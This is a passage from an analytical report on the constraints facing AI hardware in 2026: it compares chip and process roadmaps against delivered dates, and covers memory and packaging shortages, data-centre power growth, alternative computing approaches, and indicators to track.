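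Spending has limits too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 estimate that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in the third quarter to exceed the cash from their operations. They would then have to borrow, raise money or use savings. If the largest training run stopped growing in cost and length, better chips alone would take four years to supply the fivefold growth in computing power that has recently taken one year.

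The supply of chips sets another limit, because the computing power of all AI chips sold grows only about 2.5-fold a year. Once training runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute requires five times as much chip capacity each year. A run that used 5% of a year's chip output would then need all of it in a little over four years. *AI 2027*, whose computing forecasts for 2025 were mostly on schedule, also forecasts slower growth later.

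### Promised and actual dates

Unlike the State of AI Report's "hardware" predictions, which concern companies and deals, manufacturers' schedules can show whether the technology itself arrives on time.

| Product | Promised | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 (2 nm) | Second half of 2025 | Volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 | On time |
| TSMC A16 | Second half of 2026 | Ready for production, with volume depending on customers | On time, narrowly defined |
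| TSMC A14 | 2028 | Trial production due in 2027 | Open |
| Intel 20A | 2024 | Intel cancelled it | Missed |
| Intel 18A | Second half of 2024 | First products shipped around the end of 2025 | About a year late |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | First large sales in the last quarter of 2024, after a design flaw | A few months behind plan |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | Production shipments between August and October | On time |
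| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2027 | Nvidia's new rack for it reportedly delayed to 2028 | Disputed |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | – | Open |

Intel's 20A and 18A were its answers to TSMC's 2 nm process. Intel first planned 18A for 2025, then brought the date forward, so 18A was late mainly against the revised date. In July 2025 Intel warned that it might drop the next process, 14A, if it couldn't find a major customer for it. TSMC's own successor process, A14, is in a stronger position. *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that development was going to plan, and TSMC confirmed the dates in October.

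"Volume production" starts well before large numbers of chips reach buyers. TSMC's 2 nm process brought in no significant revenue until the second quarter of 2026, when it made up 3% of sales. Its share rose to 8% in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). AI chips also tend to adopt new processes late. TSMC began volume production at 3 nm in December 2022, but Nvidia didn't ship a 3 nm flagship until Rubin, more than three and a half years later. With a similar lag, A14 would reach Nvidia's main AI chips in about 2032. TSMC is trying to shorten this lag, and its 2 nm process served both phones and AI chips from the start.

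Rubin launched on time. Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) that Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Nvidia calls this its fastest product launch ever.

Rubin Ultra is due next, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'* (2026). Nvidia showed it in March in Kyber, a rack that doubles the number of processors working as one system. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026) reports that in July the research firm SemiAnalysis said Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028, reportedly because a large circuit board inside the rack is very hard to make. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, but Shilov's *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of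 Vera Rubin* (2026) notes that Jensen Huang, then chief executive, did not address the Kyber report.

Both accounts could be accurate, because Nvidia could ship Rubin Ultra in its existing racks in 2027, which would meet the date for the chip but not for the system. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, adds that Nvidia dropped a stopgap rack after customers objected, so it would have no proven way to link more of the chips together.

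### Memory, packaging and electricity

The scarcest part of an AI chip has changed several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The four largest American designers of AI chips were then buying nearly all the capacity of CoWoS, the TSMC packaging process that mounts a processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC increased that capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to estimates Epoch AI uses.

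High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips and places them beside the processor, then became the main constraint. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities, and all three had effectively sold out by May 2026. Each new chip also needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. As a result, memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

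Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, and Nvidia is acting as though it will. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. These contracts give memory makers a reason to build factories, but they also reserve much of the output for Nvidia.

Packaging is still in short supply. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看* (2026) reports that TSMC said in October it couldn't fully meet demand for CoWoS despite large expansions every year. Processors may be the next shortage. In 2025 the four designers used only about 12% of advanced silicon wafers, so they could get more by outbidding phone makers. As Rubin and other AI chips move to 3 nm, there will be less capacity left to take from other customers. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment and building more 3 nm factories, but one it has just approved won't start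 volume production until 2028.

Finished chips also need power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months. Epoch AI also reports that the record computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. At those rates, power capacity grows 2.3 times a year and computing capacity 3.3 times. The ratio, about 1.4, matches the 40% annual improvement in efficiency, so most of the growth in computing capacity comes from using more electricity and the rest from efficiency.

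The largest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt. If growth continued at the same rate for four more years, a single site would draw about 28 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Companies can spread a training run over several sites, which reduces the load on any one grid but not the total power needed. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the largest sites for 2028 should already be under construction or close to it. Meta's Hyperion, for example, should have more than twice the computing capacity of today's largest site by January 2028.

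### Chips that work differently

Some companies promise to avoid these limits by computing in a different way. Their prototypes work, but no laboratory has publicly reported using one to train a frontier model.

| Approach | How it computes | What developers have shown | What companies sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic | Light passes through components that multiply its strength | Standard image and language models on a prototype | Mostly optical links for moving data |
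| Analogue | Voltages and currents stand for numbers | Speech recognition on research chips | Small chips for cameras and similar devices |
| Neuromorphic | Units send brief signals only when something changes | A research system with 1.15 billion artificial neurons | Low-power chips for sensors |
| AI-designed | The same way as other digital chips | AI arranging parts of commercial chips | Google's AI processors and commercial design software |

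In an analogue chip, the current through a component is the voltage multiplied by the component's conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. The chip can therefore do thousands of multiplications and additions at once, where it stores the numbers. Accuracy is hard to achieve because noise changes the result slightly, and the energy needed to convert the result to digital form rises quickly with each extra bit of precision. Photonic chips have a similar problem. Small errors are often harmless when a trained model recognises speech, but they matter more in training, which adds up billions of tiny adjustments.

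One of the best photonic results came from the American company Lightmatter, which published it in *Nature* in 2025. Its processor ran several standard models almost as accurately as a conventional chip, at 65.5 trillion operations a second on about 80 watts, or roughly 0.8 trillion per watt. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 trillion for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ, but the prototype did not yet have the efficiency advantage that is the main reason for using light. Lightmatter's main commercial products use light to carry data between chips, where the advantages of light are much clearer.

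Intel's neuromorphic system, Hala Point, went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024 for research. Neuromorphic chips save energy when most of their units are idle. Today's language models do dense arithmetic that keeps a large share of the units busy at every step, so developers would probably have to change the models as well as the chips to get these savings.

AI-designed chips are the only group already in wide use, because the finished chips are conventional. Google says that AlphaChip, its system for arranging blocks of circuitry, has helped lay out several generations of its AI processors. Outside researchers have disputed whether it beats human experts and existing software, partly because Google didn't release everything they needed to repeat the work. Better design tools could still raise performance or let companies release chips more often, but they can't do much to shorten manufacturing.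 Factories make the processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and new factories take years to build.

### Indicators for chips

| Indicator | Latest position | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Volume shipments on the promised date | Rubin: nearly $20 billion in its first quarter | Rubin Ultra: $10 billion in one quarter by the end of 2027, with Kyber racks counted separately |
| Yield | Above 98% for TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages | 95% for 14-reticle packages by the end of 2028 |
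| HBM output | All three makers effectively sold out (May 2026) | Gigabytes shipped grow 2.5 times in a year while the price per gigabyte falls |
| Measured performance per watt | About 40% a year, from specification sheets | 40% a year for two years on standard tests |
| Unconventional chips | No frontier training run reported | At least 10% of the arithmetic in a frontier run |

The yield figure measures the share of packages TSMC assembles successfully, not the share of processor dies inside them that worked. TSMC calls its 2 nm yield good but gives no number. HBM output has to be measured in gigabytes rather than revenue, because revenue also rises when a shortage pushes up prices.

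MLPerf, a set of tests run by an industry consortium, is a better source for performance per watt than company announcements. It times chips on the same AI tasks and lets companies submit power measurements. *NVIDIA touts Blackwell's AI efficiency gains in racks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Nvidia's own claims about running models within a fixed power budget. Even if true, these claims may be weak evidence about efficiency in training. A fair comparison across years would keep the task and required accuracy the same and measure the power of the whole system, including the links between chips.
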